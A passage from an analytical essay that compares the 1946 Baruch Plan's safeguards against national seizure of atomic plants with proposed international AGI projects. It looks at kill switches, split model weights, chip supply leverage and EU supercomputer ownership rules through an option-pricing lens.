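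1. Spread the plants and stockpiles among countries. If one country seizes those on its territory, the others still have similar ones on theirs.
2. Make a seizure impossible to mistake for anything else. A government that sends soldiers into an international plant has shown its intentions, and the consultants attached great importance to danger signals that the public could understand at once.
3. Use the time that is left. The consultants estimated that a country would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough bombs to affect the outcome of a war, and the others could prepare or attack in the meantime.

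They wanted to lengthen that time by keeping stockpiles small, designing the plants to be as safe as possible and denaturing the fuel. Wu (1972) notes in *The Baruch Plan*, a history written for Congress, that even 25 years later nobody had shown in practice that denaturing worked.

While the group was drafting the plan, one member described how he thought a seizure would go. The ruler of an imaginary country, Ruritania, sends soldiers to throw out the authority's staff and take the factory. Even with scientists working for him, he needs about a year to make a bomb. The authority's other members get no satisfactory answer about their missing inspectors, so they go to war with conventional weapons, and their aircraft target the factory first.

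### How much of a lead a seizure would give

The effect of spreading the plants can be measured in time. Suppose a country needs five years to build a bomb from nothing, or 12 months if it already has a suitable plant, and the other countries react one month after a seizure. A country that had prepared in secret might need only three months.

| Situation | Seizing country has a bomb after | Others have a bomb after | Lead |
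|---|---|---|---|
| One country hosts all the plants | 12 months | 61 months | 49 months |
| Several countries host plants | 12 months | 13 months | 1 month |
| Several countries host plants, and the seizing country has prepared in secret | 3 months | 13 months | 10 months |

Spreading the plants removes most of the lead, but not an advantage in preparation. To counter that advantage, the plan relied on the authority noticing the preparations, or on the others attacking before the bombs were ready.

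The other countries would close the gap by taking over the plants on their own territory. The authority would then lose all its plants, and an arms race would begin. The balance would therefore protect the members from one another more than it protected the authority. The consultants accepted this because they intended the balance partly as protection in case the authority or the United Nations collapsed.

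The balance would also have taken years to create, and the consultants left the timetable to negotiation. Until then, the plants, stockpiles and bombs would have stayed in the United States, which would have been the country best placed to break the agreement and keep everything.

### Baruch's penalties

According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, who had advised two earlier presidents, to present the American proposal because he trusted him to defend American interests. Baruch thought the consultants had designed only a warning system. Lilienthal agreed, but argued that absolute security was impossible.

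Baruch's speech to the commission on June 14, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the idea of distributing the plants and stockpiles around the world. But he added penalties, which he wanted to be as immediate and certain as possible. The offenses included seizing any plant or other property that the authority owned or licensed, possessing a bomb, separating material for one, and interfering with the authority's work.

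The United Nations Security Council would decide on the punishment, but under the United Nations Charter, any of its five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could veto the decision. Baruch wanted to remove the veto for atomic offenses, because otherwise a permanent member could seize a plant and block its own punishment. He also argued that there would be no time for a long debate, since a country that seized a plant might have a bomb in 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared.

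When Baruch's team discussed the penalties, Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed them, apparently as unworkable. The ultimate penalty was war, and a vote in the Security Council could not by itself make countries willing to fight a great power. Wu explains that the United States had itself supported the veto when the Charter was drafted because it would not let others order its forces into action without its consent.

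The Charter lets countries defend themselves against an armed attack without the Security Council's approval. A later American memorandum suggested that the atomic treaty might define "armed attack" to include some of the preparations for one. If that definition had covered seizing a plant, other countries could have responded to a seizure even if the veto remained.

### Why the Soviet Union refused

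Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered Baruch on June 19 with a proposal to ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones (quoted in an American telegram, Smith 1946). The Soviet Union wanted this done before international control began, while the Americans wanted control first and would not say exactly when they would give up their bombs.

Gromyko said it might be fatal to weaken the rule that the permanent members must agree on matters of peace and security. The Soviet Union had few allies in the United Nations, so without a veto it could expect to lose votes to the United States. It also objected to international ownership and inspection as interference in a country's internal affairs. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, called the whole plan a device for preserving the American monopoly, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

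The veto alone probably did not decide the matter. In August 1945 Stalin had launched a crash program to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Wu cites Bechhoefer, who wrote about the negotiations and thought Baruch's stand on the veto let the Soviet Union oppose the plan "for the wrong reason". In 1947 the Soviet Union offered to let the control body make some decisions by majority vote, and Wu thinks the Americans may have missed a chance to bargain over this.

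The commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals at the end of 1946, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could still veto the proposals in the Security Council, and the plan was "a dead letter by early 1947", according to OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US Department of Energy. The commission kept working out details, and its second report, in September 1947, proposed that the treaty itself set the rules for distributing plants and stockpiles, because the question was too important to leave to the authority. The talks stopped in November 1949, two months after news of the first Soviet atomic test.

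No country ever handed a plant to the authority, so the episode shows how governments understood the danger of seizure but not whether the remedy would have worked. It also gives some evidence of what an option on a plant was worth to one country. The Soviet Union would probably have received plants on its own territory, which it could later have seized, and it still refused to join. If the authority would have needed six years to build a plant there, and the Soviet Union could make its own bomb in three, the option would have added little, and the Soviet Union would have had to let foreigners run its uranium mines to get it. A country that needed twenty years to build a bomb alone would have had much more reason to accept.

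### Dispersal and penalties in option terms

Each country hosting one of the authority's plants would have held an option to expropriate it, as Saudi Arabia did with Aramco. Here, though, the gain from expropriation, G, is military and depends on what rivals own. Spreading the plants across countries lowers G because the other hosts have plants too, and penalties raise the exercise price, K.

Suppose a country that hosts every plant would gain 100 by seizing them. It would lose 200 if the others punished it, but the chance of that is only one in four, so its expected loss, K, is 50 and seizure would leave it better off. Seizure would leave it worse off if dispersal cut the gain to 20, or if the plants stayed where they are but the chance of punishment rose to three in four, which would raise K to 150.

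If the country can veto its own punishment and nobody acts outside the Security Council, K falls to zero and even the gain of 20 makes seizure worthwhile. Dispersal therefore works best when the country would also lose something by seizing a plant, which is an argument for Baruch's addition. Even without a formal penalty, supplying the host with cheap electricity would help, because the host would lose it if others bombed the plant.

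But dispersal can weaken the threat of punishment. Suppose the other countries would lose 60 by fighting a war to punish the seizure. If one country hosts every plant, they would lose 80 by leaving the seizure unpunished, so they have reason to fight. If they have plants of their own, they might lose only 15 from the same seizure, and they would do better to take over those plants than to go to war. A country that expects this response has less reason to fear punishment.

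### More plants for more countries to seize

Dispersal also gives more governments a plant they could seize. Baruch said another country might need several years to make a bomb from scratch, but perhaps 12 months if it seized one of the authority's plants.

Suppose each host has a 2 percent chance of seizing its plants in any year, independently of the others. With one host, the chance of at least one seizure in ten years is 18 percent. With five hosts, it is 64 percent. If dispersal makes seizure less attractive and halves each host's yearly chance, the ten-year chance with five hosts is still 40 percent. Dispersal would then be worthwhile only if a seizure did less than about half as much harm as it would with a single host.

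The hosts might not act independently, either. A country that suspects its neighbor of preparing a seizure has a reason to prepare as well, or even to move first, since a prepared country has a lead of ten months in the table above. Its precautions may then alarm the neighbor. The clear danger signal that the consultants wanted would help prevent false alarms about a seizure, but not suspicions of secret preparations.

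The best reply is that other countries were going to build such plants anyway. The consultants expected the American monopoly to disappear within five to twenty years, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb after three. In a country like the Soviet Union, an international plant would have replaced a national one, and its foreign staff could at least have raised the alarm.

This reply is weaker for countries that would not have built a plant themselves, because dispersing the plants would have brought them much closer to a bomb. The authority could have avoided that by putting plants only in the major powers, the only countries the consultants claimed would have no need to feel insecure. But a smaller country without a plant would then have had none to rely on if a powerful neighbor seized one.

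## What members could take from a proposed international AI project

A government could have seized the property of the atomic authority proposed in 1946 only by sending people to the site. An international AI project would also own large physical assets, mainly data centers full of specialized chips. But its most valuable product would be a computer file containing the model's weights, a vast set of numbers that are adjusted during training until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, so a member could take the product by copying the file, without seizing the data centers.

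### Four proposals

Proposals of this kind usually aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the economically useful work that people do. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a treaty banning advanced AI development everywhere except at one highly secure facility, and suggested a neutral host such as Singapore. With a single site, only the host country could seize the project, but it could seize all of it. In 1946 the Americans had proposed spreading atomic energy facilities across several countries instead.

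Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading AI and chip companies. The computers would be in the United States, guarded by American security agencies. Belfield doubts that the members would vote and thinks the US government would more likely consult the others and then decide. It would still have to keep most of them reasonably content, because they could withdraw. In the somewhat similar F-35 fighter program, allies share the costs but get limited access. Belfield also cites the Manhattan Project, to which Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists, but the United States denied them the bomb after the war.

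*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a project that excludes both the United States and China. Its members would be "bridge powers", countries with strong AI research but too little money and computing power to compete alone. They would pool their resources at a few core sites.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is the most specific of the four. Forethought, a research group, published it as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. The plan is modeled on Intelsat, the international organization that ran the global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* explains that Intelsat's members invested capital, voted in proportion to their use of the system, and received a financial return, satellite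 service and technical information. Intelsat became a private company in 2001. The comparison is imperfect because Intelsat's satellites were in orbit, where no member could seize them with troops.

| | Forethought | Belfield | Abecassis and colleagues | Hausenloy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine founders, then other countries and companies that buy shares | United States, allied democracies, companies | Bridge powers | All countries willing to sign |
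| Shares | 52 percent for the United States | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Votes | In proportion to shares | US government decides | Not stated | Not stated |
| Owner of the computers | Not stated | The partnership buys the chips | Not stated | Not stated |
| Owner of the trained model | The project | Not stated | Founders would settle the rights | Not stated |
| Site of the computers | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | United States | A few core sites, with some work spread among members | One neutral country |
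| Leaving | Not stated | Allowed, without terms | Not stated | Not stated |
| Buying out a member | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

None of the four proposals gives a member an explicit option to buy out another member or to sell back its own share. Only Belfield mentions leaving, without explaining whether a departing ally would get its money back. Any option in these projects would therefore be implicit, and its value would depend on what each member could keep in a dispute.

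### Shares and votes in Forethought's plan

The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the chip supply. Although Taiwan has chip factories, Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

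The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent, an average of just under 2 percent each. Another 10 percent would go to countries that agree not to train the most advanced models themselves. The project would sell the remaining 23 percent in stages to other countries and to companies, but companies would get no votes.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what aims to give the model and when to release its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The United States could block these decisions but not impose them. Even if all eight other founders sided with it, together they would have 67 percent of the votes, just above the two-thirds threshold.

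This balance depends on how the project counts shares that carry no vote. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and those shares were not counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5 percent of the vote. It could then win any vote by itself, limited only by the rule about six founders.

The draft treaty that Forethought attaches to the plan omits that rule and the technical safeguards against a seizure. It also makes enforcement a major decision, so the United States could block action against itself, which is the problem Baruch saw in the Security Council veto.

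The treaty would be temporary, and the members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. By then, the United States might no longer need an ally that had paid its share and supplied its chips, as Vernon's theory of the obsolescing bargain would predict.

### Shut-off switches

Forethought worries mainly that the United States might help to create AGI and then take full control of the data centers. The plan therefore gives the leaders of all nine founding countries access to "kill switches", so if one government seized a data center, its former partners could still shut it down.

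The plan does not settle whether one founder could use the switches alone. If so, a founder might shut down the project by mistake or threaten to do so to get its way on something else. If each of the nine founders had a 1 percent chance per year of causing a needless shutdown, the project would face about a 9 percent chance of one each year. If all nine had to act together, the United States could block a shutdown. Requiring five or six founders to agree would avoid both problems, though shutting down the project in an emergency would take longer.

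A switch also has to work after the host has taken the building, when soldiers could cut the cables that carry the signal or engineers could remove the device. Belfield describes a different control, part of a separate agreement on chips, under which the chips would start a large training run only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic signature. Cutting the cables would not bypass this control, because the run would not start without the signatures. The drawback is that any party could veto any large run.

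A footnote to the Forethought plan describes a milder version in case the United States does not accept the switches. Each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy its share at any time. The United States would keep its own chips after a seizure but could not count on keeping anyone else's.

### Splitting the weights

Shut-off switches don't work against a member that has copied the model and can run it elsewhere. To guard against this, Forethought proposes encrypting the weights and dividing them among the nine founders, so that six would have to agree to unlock them.

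One way to do this is Shamir's secret sharing. In a simpler case, there are three founders, any two of them can unlock the weights, and the key is the number 7. The project picks a line that starts at 7 where x = 0, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each founder one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two founders can work out the line from their points and find the key. One founder alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point could start at any value. To require six founders, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine. In practice, the key would be an enormous number.

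This protects weights in storage. But a computer needs the weights in usable form to run the model, so any country that hosts a working data center has usable weights inside its borders. Abecassis and colleagues raise the same concern about renting foreign computers, since the provider could exploit its physical access to them. They add that better hardware security may make this much harder.

Splitting the weights also creates a risk for the United States. Each founder counts equally toward unlocking the weights, but votes depend on financial contributions, so any six of the other eight founders could unlock the weights without American consent, even though they could never win a vote to release them. With half the computers on their soil, they could then run the model without the United States, unless it used its own access to the switches to stop them.

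The plan has other safeguards against other kinds of defection:

| Defection | Safeguard in Forethought's plan | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A member trains a rival model with what it has learned | Members need the project's approval for any training run above a set amount of computing | Better methods may need less computing |
| An outside country steals the weights | Very strong security | Every added site and member gives spies another target |
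| An outside country races to build its own model | Countries that hold back get shares, access to the models and AI-related trade | A country close to success may prefer to go on alone |

### What a host could seize

The assets of an AI project differ in how well they would survive a takeover:

| Asset | Could the host seize it? | Could a member copy it without taking it? | What it needs to keep working |
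|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and power supply | Yes | No | Chips, fuel, maintenance |
| Chips | Yes, unless a partner locks or destroys them | No | Replacements from abroad, any required approvals |
| Weights | Yes, if it can get a usable copy | Yes | Chips to run the model, people to improve it |
| Code and data | Yes, if they are on its soil | Yes | People who understand them |
| Staff | No, though it can stop some from leaving | In part, by learning from them | Chips, pay, colleagues |

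The buildings would be the easiest thing for the host to take. It already supplies the land and probably the electricity, and nobody can move a power station abroad. Belfield expected a leading data center in 2030 to need about 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Even an empty site with that much power is valuable to someone who can fill it with chips, though not to anyone else.

A host can also seize the chips, but it probably can't replace them. American companies design the most advanced ones, Taiwan's TSMC makes them, and the Dutch company ASML builds machines the factories depend on. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted members to stop selling chips to any signatory that broke the treaty. A government that seized a data center might therefore get only one generation of chips.

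That generation would soon fall behind. Abecassis and colleagues put the cost of the leading group of AI computers at $3 billion in 2025 and projected $20.6 billion for 2028. If a host had seized the leading computers in 2025 and bought nothing afterwards, its computers would have cost about a seventh as much as the leading group in 2028. An oilfield holds its value much better, which is one reason the Aramco comparison is imperfect.

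The United States could put the same pressure on the bridge powers without breaking any agreement. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that their project would depend on American-made chips, so the United States could weaken it by refusing to sell them, even though it would host none of the computers and own no share.

Spreading the computers among members limits what any one of them can seize, but it can also slow training. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when the work was spread out. Belfield also thinks several sites would be harder to secure and monitor than one.

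As with Aramco, a government gains from a takeover only if what it keeps, minus compensation and penalties, is worth more than its existing share. This example values Forethought's project at 100 and assumes for now that its value is proportional to its computers. The half of the computers outside the United States is spread evenly across the other eight founders.

| Who takes over, and what it gets | Value kept | Value of its existing share | Gain before compensation and penalties |
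|---|---|---|---|
| United States, computers on its soil only | 50 | 52 | −2 |
| United States, with the weights and most of the staff as well | 80 | 52 | 28 |
| One other founder, computers on its soil only | 6.25 | 1.9 | 4.4 |

The 80 is only an illustration, but the United States could plausibly keep that much because it has plenty of other chips to run the model on. The computers alone would give it no financial reason to break the agreement. For a small founder, the computers alone would be worth more than its share, so it would have a financial reason to break the agreement unless it expected some penalty.

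### What a member could copy

The 1946 plan relied on seizures being obvious, but a member might copy the weights without giving any signal, because the other members would lose nothing they could see.

Penalties deter copying less than they deter seizure, because copying is harder to detect. If a copy is worth 40 to a member and the others would impose a penalty of 100, the member can expect to gain by copying whenever the chance of being caught is below 40 percent. The same penalty would be more than enough to deter a seizure of equal value that everyone would notice.

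Outsiders can copy weights too. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that without a government's help it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing weights. A project run by governments would have that help, but each member that helped guard the weights would also learn how the others guarded them.

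Under one version of Belfield's partnership, the partnership could send the model's weights to a licensed company or public agency in each member country, so members would not need to steal them. The company or agency would adapt the model to local uses and sell access to it. Belfield compares this to a central plant that sends enriched uranium to power stations, with inspectors to check that nobody diverts it. The comparison is partly misleading, because inspectors can weigh uranium and notice that some is missing, but copying a file leaves the original unchanged.

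Belfield does not explain whether an ally that withdrew would have to delete its copy of the model. If it could keep the copy, the right to withdraw would work like a call option on the current model, with an exercise price close to zero apart from the loss of later versions. That loss may be large, and a member that left with its copy just before its partners trained a much better model would have gained little.

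A stolen copy of the model would lose value more slowly if the model could do AI research. Abecassis and colleagues expect AI that matches the best researchers to widen the lead of whoever has it. A member could then use the copy to replace some of the staff it had lost, and the best time to defect would be soon after the project succeeded. Forethought's safeguards are meant for this period.

Code raises similar problems. Abecassis and colleagues point out that leading AI companies rely on trade secrets more than on patents. A trade secret loses most of its value once others learn it, whereas a patent holder can still sue after others learn how the invention works. Abecassis and colleagues propose that the founding agreement cover secrets that the members develop together, as well as patents.

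Most training data is already public, so a member gains little by copying it. The exceptions are expensive sets of examples labeled by experts and private data from the members' own industries. A member can protect this data by keeping it in its own country and using federated learning, in which each country trains the model on its own data and sends the others only the resulting changes.

### Staff and the companies that employ them

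A host government that seized the project's laboratories would lose some of the value it hoped to take if doing so drove the researchers away. It couldn't force them to think, and many of them would be foreigners. According to Abecassis and colleagues, 87 of the 100 most cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Forethought lists a ban on working for American AI projects among the threats that other countries could make.

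A member could reduce its dependence on foreigners by sending its own scientists to work on the project, much as Saudi Arabia had Aramco train Saudis. The scientists would return with knowledge that a shut-off switch could not remove. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted staff to sign agreements not to work on similar projects after they left, but a government building a rival project would be unlikely to enforce them against its own citizens.

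Secrecy may limit how much the allies learn. Belfield notes that many secure government facilities employ only citizens. If the facilities housing the American computers employed only US citizens, the other members would pay for research that few of their people ever saw.

Forethought's proposed project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the model. The project would own the models, but the companies would still employ the researchers. If the contractors were American, much of the staff would probably be in the United States, even if half the computers were elsewhere. The United States might therefore keep more of the project's value after a breakup than its half of the computers would suggest.

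The American government could also nationalize the companies, but Belfield thinks this very unlikely. Buying them at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, and taking them for less would meet strong legal and political opposition. Staff receive much of their pay in company shares, so a cheap takeover would hurt the people whose cooperation the government would most need.

### How the European Union hands over its supercomputers

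The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, a multinational venture, already has written rules on who gets its machines. It buys supercomputers with money from the European Union, about thirty countries and private partners, and places them in member states. It provides computing to many users and does not aim to build one shared AGI, but it has had to decide what a host may keep, which the four proposals leave open.

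The rules that the European Union adopted in 2021 depend on the type of machine:

| Type of machine | Owner at first | Union's maximum share of the purchase cost | When it can change hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most powerful | Joint undertaking | 50 percent | After at least five years, if the governing board decides |
| Mid-range | Joint undertaking and the host's side together | 35 percent | When the accounts have written off its full cost |
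| For industrial users | Joint undertaking, alone or with private partners | 35 percent | After at least four years, to the private partners |

The new owner pays the "residual value", which is what the machine, or the joint undertaking's part of it, is still worth after depreciation. For example, the Union might pay €35 million of the €100 million cost of a mid-range machine. If the machine lost value evenly over five years, the joint undertaking's part would be worth €14 million after three years and nothing after five.

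None of this gives the host a call option. For the most powerful machines, the governing board may sell them to someone else or scrap them, and the Union holds half the board's votes. For mid-range machines, the transfer is compulsory when the time comes, so it is a sale agreed in advance, like BMW's purchase in China once the contract was signed. The host gets a machine cheaply, but only when it is old. Belfield's partnership would likewise pass its used chips on to members after moving to the next generation.

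While the joint undertaking owns a machine, the partners divide its computing time. The Union gets time in proportion to what it paid, up to half on the most powerful machines, and the host country or group of countries gets the rest. A host that wants computing power therefore already has much of the machine's time and would gain less by seizing it.

A member can leave on six months' notice but has no right to a refund under the statutes. If the joint undertaking closes, only the remaining members share any surplus, in proportion to their contributions. This gives members some reason to stay until the end.

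Disputes over hosting agreements go to the Court of Justice of the European Union. A host that kept a machine unlawfully would face a court whose authority it has already accepted, and would risk its other benefits of membership. An AI project between the United States and its allies would have no such court unless its founders created one, so the European rules might work less well there.

In January 2026 the EU extended the system to "AI gigafactories", very large data centers for training and running advanced models. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) allows the EU to pay up to 17 percent of the cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, and the participating countries must at least match this. A consortium, usually including private companies, pays the rest and runs the site. The joint undertaking owns the EU's part for at least five years.

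If the consortium then takes over the Union's share, it compensates the Union with computing time instead of cash. If the equipment cost €3 billion and has kept a fifth of its value, the Union's 17 percent would be worth €102 million, and it would receive computing time of that value. This suits a public partner that joined to use the computers, because it keeps its access after giving up ownership.

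The regulation also requires a public body to approve any change in who ultimately controls a gigafactory and any move of critical assets outside the Union. The body has members from the European Commission and the countries that provided money. A foreign company could not buy the consortium and ship the chips abroad without the body's approval. The rule offers less protection against a host government, which might have a seat on the body.

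The Union may also give free computing time to European projects that train open models, which public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe could then use. No member would need to steal the weights of an open model. But the other proposals could not do this without giving up control over who uses the model, and that control is a large part of why Forethought and Hausenloy and colleagues want a project.

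## Whether states would join an AI project for the option to nationalize

A state that joins an international AI project might end up with chips, trained staff or a usable copy of the model within its reach. Kogut's theory suggests that it might have joined for that reason. But governments also join projects to get access, share costs or avoid being left out, so the option to nationalize helps explain their choice only if it adds to those motives.

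### Why the option might be attractive

Joining can cost little compared with what the project may eventually be worth. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates that a project run by "middle powers", such as the European Union, Canada and Australia, would cost roughly $500 billion over four years. A country with a 2 percent share would pay $10 billion. It would lose only that contribution if the project failed, while control of even part of a project that built AGI could be worth many times as much.

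Membership can also give a country things it could not easily get by itself. Forethought's draft treaty gives members the right to buy the most advanced chips. Leicht expects some governments to want the project's money spent at home, and some to want a secure data center on their own soil for national security work.

A member would also know better when to act. The board Forethought proposes would include every country that contributed more than 1 percent of the investment, so those countries would hear early if training was going unusually well. An outside government might find out only after the project had tightened its security.

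A government can join an AI project for other reasons and keep the option of seizing it later, in case AI becomes more important than it expected. Leicht describes a future in which the owners of the best AI are as powerful as any nation, and countries without their own system are at their mercy. A government that believed this would accept heavy penalties to get control of such a system.

### When a seizure would pay

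The rule for Saudi Arabia and Aramco applies here too. If a government owns a share α of a project worth V, and a seizure would cost it P in compensation and S in penalties, it gains only if the surviving share r meets the condition

r > α + (P + S)/V.

Suppose a host owns 30 percent of a project worth 100, would pay 10 in compensation and would suffer penalties of 20. The host gains from seizing the project only if more than 60 percent of its value survives. If the same project is worth 400, the threshold falls to 37.5 percent.

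| Value of the project | Seizure pays if more than this share survives |
|---|---|
| 50 | 90 percent |
| 100 | 60 percent |
| 200 | 45 percent |
| 400 | 37.5 percent |
| 1,000 | 33 percent |

The threshold falls because compensation and penalties stay the same while the project's value rises. If the host had to pay market value for the other 70 percent, it could never gain by nationalizing. Penalties might also grow with the project. Forethought's proposal would shut uncooperative countries out of AI-related trade, a penalty that would hurt more as AI became more useful. If compensation and penalties both rose in proportion to the project's value, the threshold would stay at 60 percent.

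How much of the project's value survives nationalization depends partly on how much the project still needs its staff. Leicht expects most workers at a leading AI developer in 2027 to be AI agents, which write and run the code and report the results. A host that seized the agents along with the computers would lose less when foreign researchers left. More of the value would also survive if most of the chips were at one site, or if the host had plenty of other chips and a domestic company had developed the model.

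A host that nationalized the project would keep less of value if the model went out of date quickly. According to InternetUA (2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, specialists in security technology and data analysis, point out that leading models are very expensive to train but new versions can appear within months. A host that kept the computers but could not train a successor would soon own an outdated model.

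Suppose that half the project's value would survive a seizure, and that the project has a one-in-ten chance of being worth 400 and will otherwise be worth 100. At 100, the host does better to keep its share. At 400, a seizure leaves it with 200 − 30 = 170, compared with 120 for its share, so it gains 50. The option is therefore worth 5 on average.

A host that could not tell the two cases apart would not seize the project, because seizing it would yield 0.5 × 130 − 30 = 35 on average, while its share is worth 39. The option's value therefore depends on good information about progress, which is one benefit of membership.

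Even an unreliable shut-off switch can remove the host's gain from seizing the project. If the switch has more than a 25 percent chance of destroying everything the host would otherwise keep, the average surviving share falls from 50 percent to below 37.5 percent. The host then has no financial reason to seize the project, even when it is worth 400.

### Reasons to doubt the motive

A government can already seize whatever is on its soil, so joining a project adds to the value of that power only through what the project brings into the country. Suppose a government's power to seize the private data centers in its country is worth 8 to it, and would be worth 12 if the project built one there too. Joining would then add 4. If the project used a site and an electricity supply that a private data center would otherwise have used, joining might add nothing.

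The other members will also foresee the danger. In the example above, their 70 percent is worth 280 if the project succeeds, and a seizure would leave them with 10 in compensation. They lose 270 one time in ten, or 27 on average, so they would spend up to 27 to remove an option worth only 5 to the host.

If the host could make a binding promise not to seize the project, it would sell the option to the other members for between 5 and 27. But it could take the payment and seize the project later. The other members would therefore probably prefer to charge the host more for its share, add safeguards, or keep the machines out of its reach, as France did with the plant that Iran had helped to pay for. The host is likely to keep the option only where safeguards would cost too much or the other members underestimate the risk.

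Members also have strong reasons to join that are unrelated to seizure. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on OECD.AI, describes a "dependency dilemma" in which a country that relies on foreign AI may lose access at any time, but one that avoids it may fall behind. Leicht gives an example from 2026, when the American government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading model. The government acted for domestic reasons, but its allies also lost access.

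The OECD.AI article compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Countries could share the large cost of training and then each run their own copy of the model at home. A member with its own lawful copy would already have much of what it could get from a seizure. The main thing left to take would be the means of training the next model, which is the part most likely to stop working without the other members.

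Belfield expects access to advanced chips to be a key incentive for joining, since the largest training runs may soon be too expensive for all but the richest companies and states. Any of these motives alone could be enough for a country to join, so joining is very weak evidence that it wanted an option to nationalize.

### The United States and other hosts

The United States would own 52 percent of Forethought's project. With the same compensation and penalties as before, it would gain from seizing a project worth 100 only if more than 82 percent of the value survived. For a project worth 400, the threshold would be 59.5 percent. If 80 percent survived, as assumed earlier for a seizure in which the United States kept the weights and most of the staff, it would lose 2 by seizing the project at a value of 100 but gain 82 at a value of 400.

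But the United States could build the AI alone and own all of it from the start. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call this the "US National Project" and consider it unacceptably dangerous. In their scenario, the American government races to develop advanced AI and gain unilateral control over it worldwide. An American government that mainly wanted ownership would have little reason to accept partners who hosted half of the computers.

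Forethought says partners would make it easier for the United States to get money, foreign researchers, and first place in line when chips are scarce. It adds that top American researchers might be more willing to join an international project than a purely national one. If the project cost $500 billion, and other countries and companies bought the full 38 percent of shares open to them, they would contribute $190 billion.

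If the United States seized the project, it would keep what this money had already bought, but it would probably lose the foreign staff and later deliveries of equipment. The option would therefore be worth most to the United States late in the project, when its partners had paid and could not take their contributions back.

Forethought thinks a joint project is more likely if American leaders expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI advances extremely fast. Other countries would then be more willing to threaten the United States to get a place in the project, and the United States would be willing to make larger sacrifices. But American leaders would also expect the project to be enormously valuable, so the conditions most likely to produce it would also make its host most tempted to seize it.

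Joining could bring smaller hosts computers they would not otherwise get. Leicht names Australia, Canada and Norway as attractive locations. But a small founder would gain so little from the computers alone that even modest penalties would deter it from nationalizing them.

### Equipment suppliers and small investors

Forethought suggests that the countries essential to the chip supply, such as the Netherlands and Japan, could threaten to stop supplying the United States, or to supply China instead. They therefore have power over the project without hosting any of it.

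They can use this power to make a seizure less attractive. Suppose a seized project worth 100 would keep 80 percent of its value if the host could still buy new chips, but only 50 percent if it could not. A host with a 30 percent share would gain from the seizure if it could still buy chips and lose if it could not. But a ban on new equipment takes time to have an effect because installed chips keep working, so it might not deter a host that expected the model to give it a decisive advantage within months.

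The suppliers have this power whether or not they join, and joining might weaken it. Forethought sees several benefits for the United States, including promises of a certain number of chips and perhaps a guarantee that the best ones would go only to the project. A supplier that gave up some of its power this way would want something in return, such as a founder's vote and access to the shut-off switches, which would give it another source of power over the project without nationalizing anything.

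Leicht would use the same power to protect a project that excluded the United States. If the Americans stopped selling chips to the project, its members would stop selling the machines and raw materials that American AI depends on. Leicht considers this highly risky, because the members would be using their best bargaining tool to protect a single project.

A country that only buys shares has nothing to nationalize unless it can copy the model, however valuable the project becomes. It might also get some shares for free. Forethought's proposal reserves 10 percent of the project's equity for countries that hold back, with half split equally and half by population. If 190 countries qualified, the equal split would give each about 0.026 percent of the project's equity. A country that paid for a larger stake would probably want profits, chips or a vote rather than the option to nationalize.

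### The American government's warrant on Intel

A government can also obtain an option openly, by contract. The United States did this in August 2025 with the chipmaker Intel. According to Intel, the government agreed to buy 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, at $20.47 each, using $8.9 billion it had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid out. The government received no board seat and must vote with the board on most matters.

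The government also received a warrant, a call option issued by the company itself. Under the terms in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the government can buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each within five years, but only if Intel's stake in its foundry, the business that manufactures chips, falls below 51 percent. The foundry had an operating loss of $10.3 billion in 2025, so Intel's shareholders might well want to sell it.

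The warrant makes selling control of the foundry more expensive for Intel's other shareholders, because the government could then buy new shares below their market price. The cost depends on the share price:

| Date | Share price | Government's gain if it could use the warrant |
|---|---|---|
| Late August 2025 | $24.69 | $1.1 billion |
| June 22, 2026 | $140.94 | $29.1 billion |
| November 6, 2026 | $56.28 | $8.7 billion |

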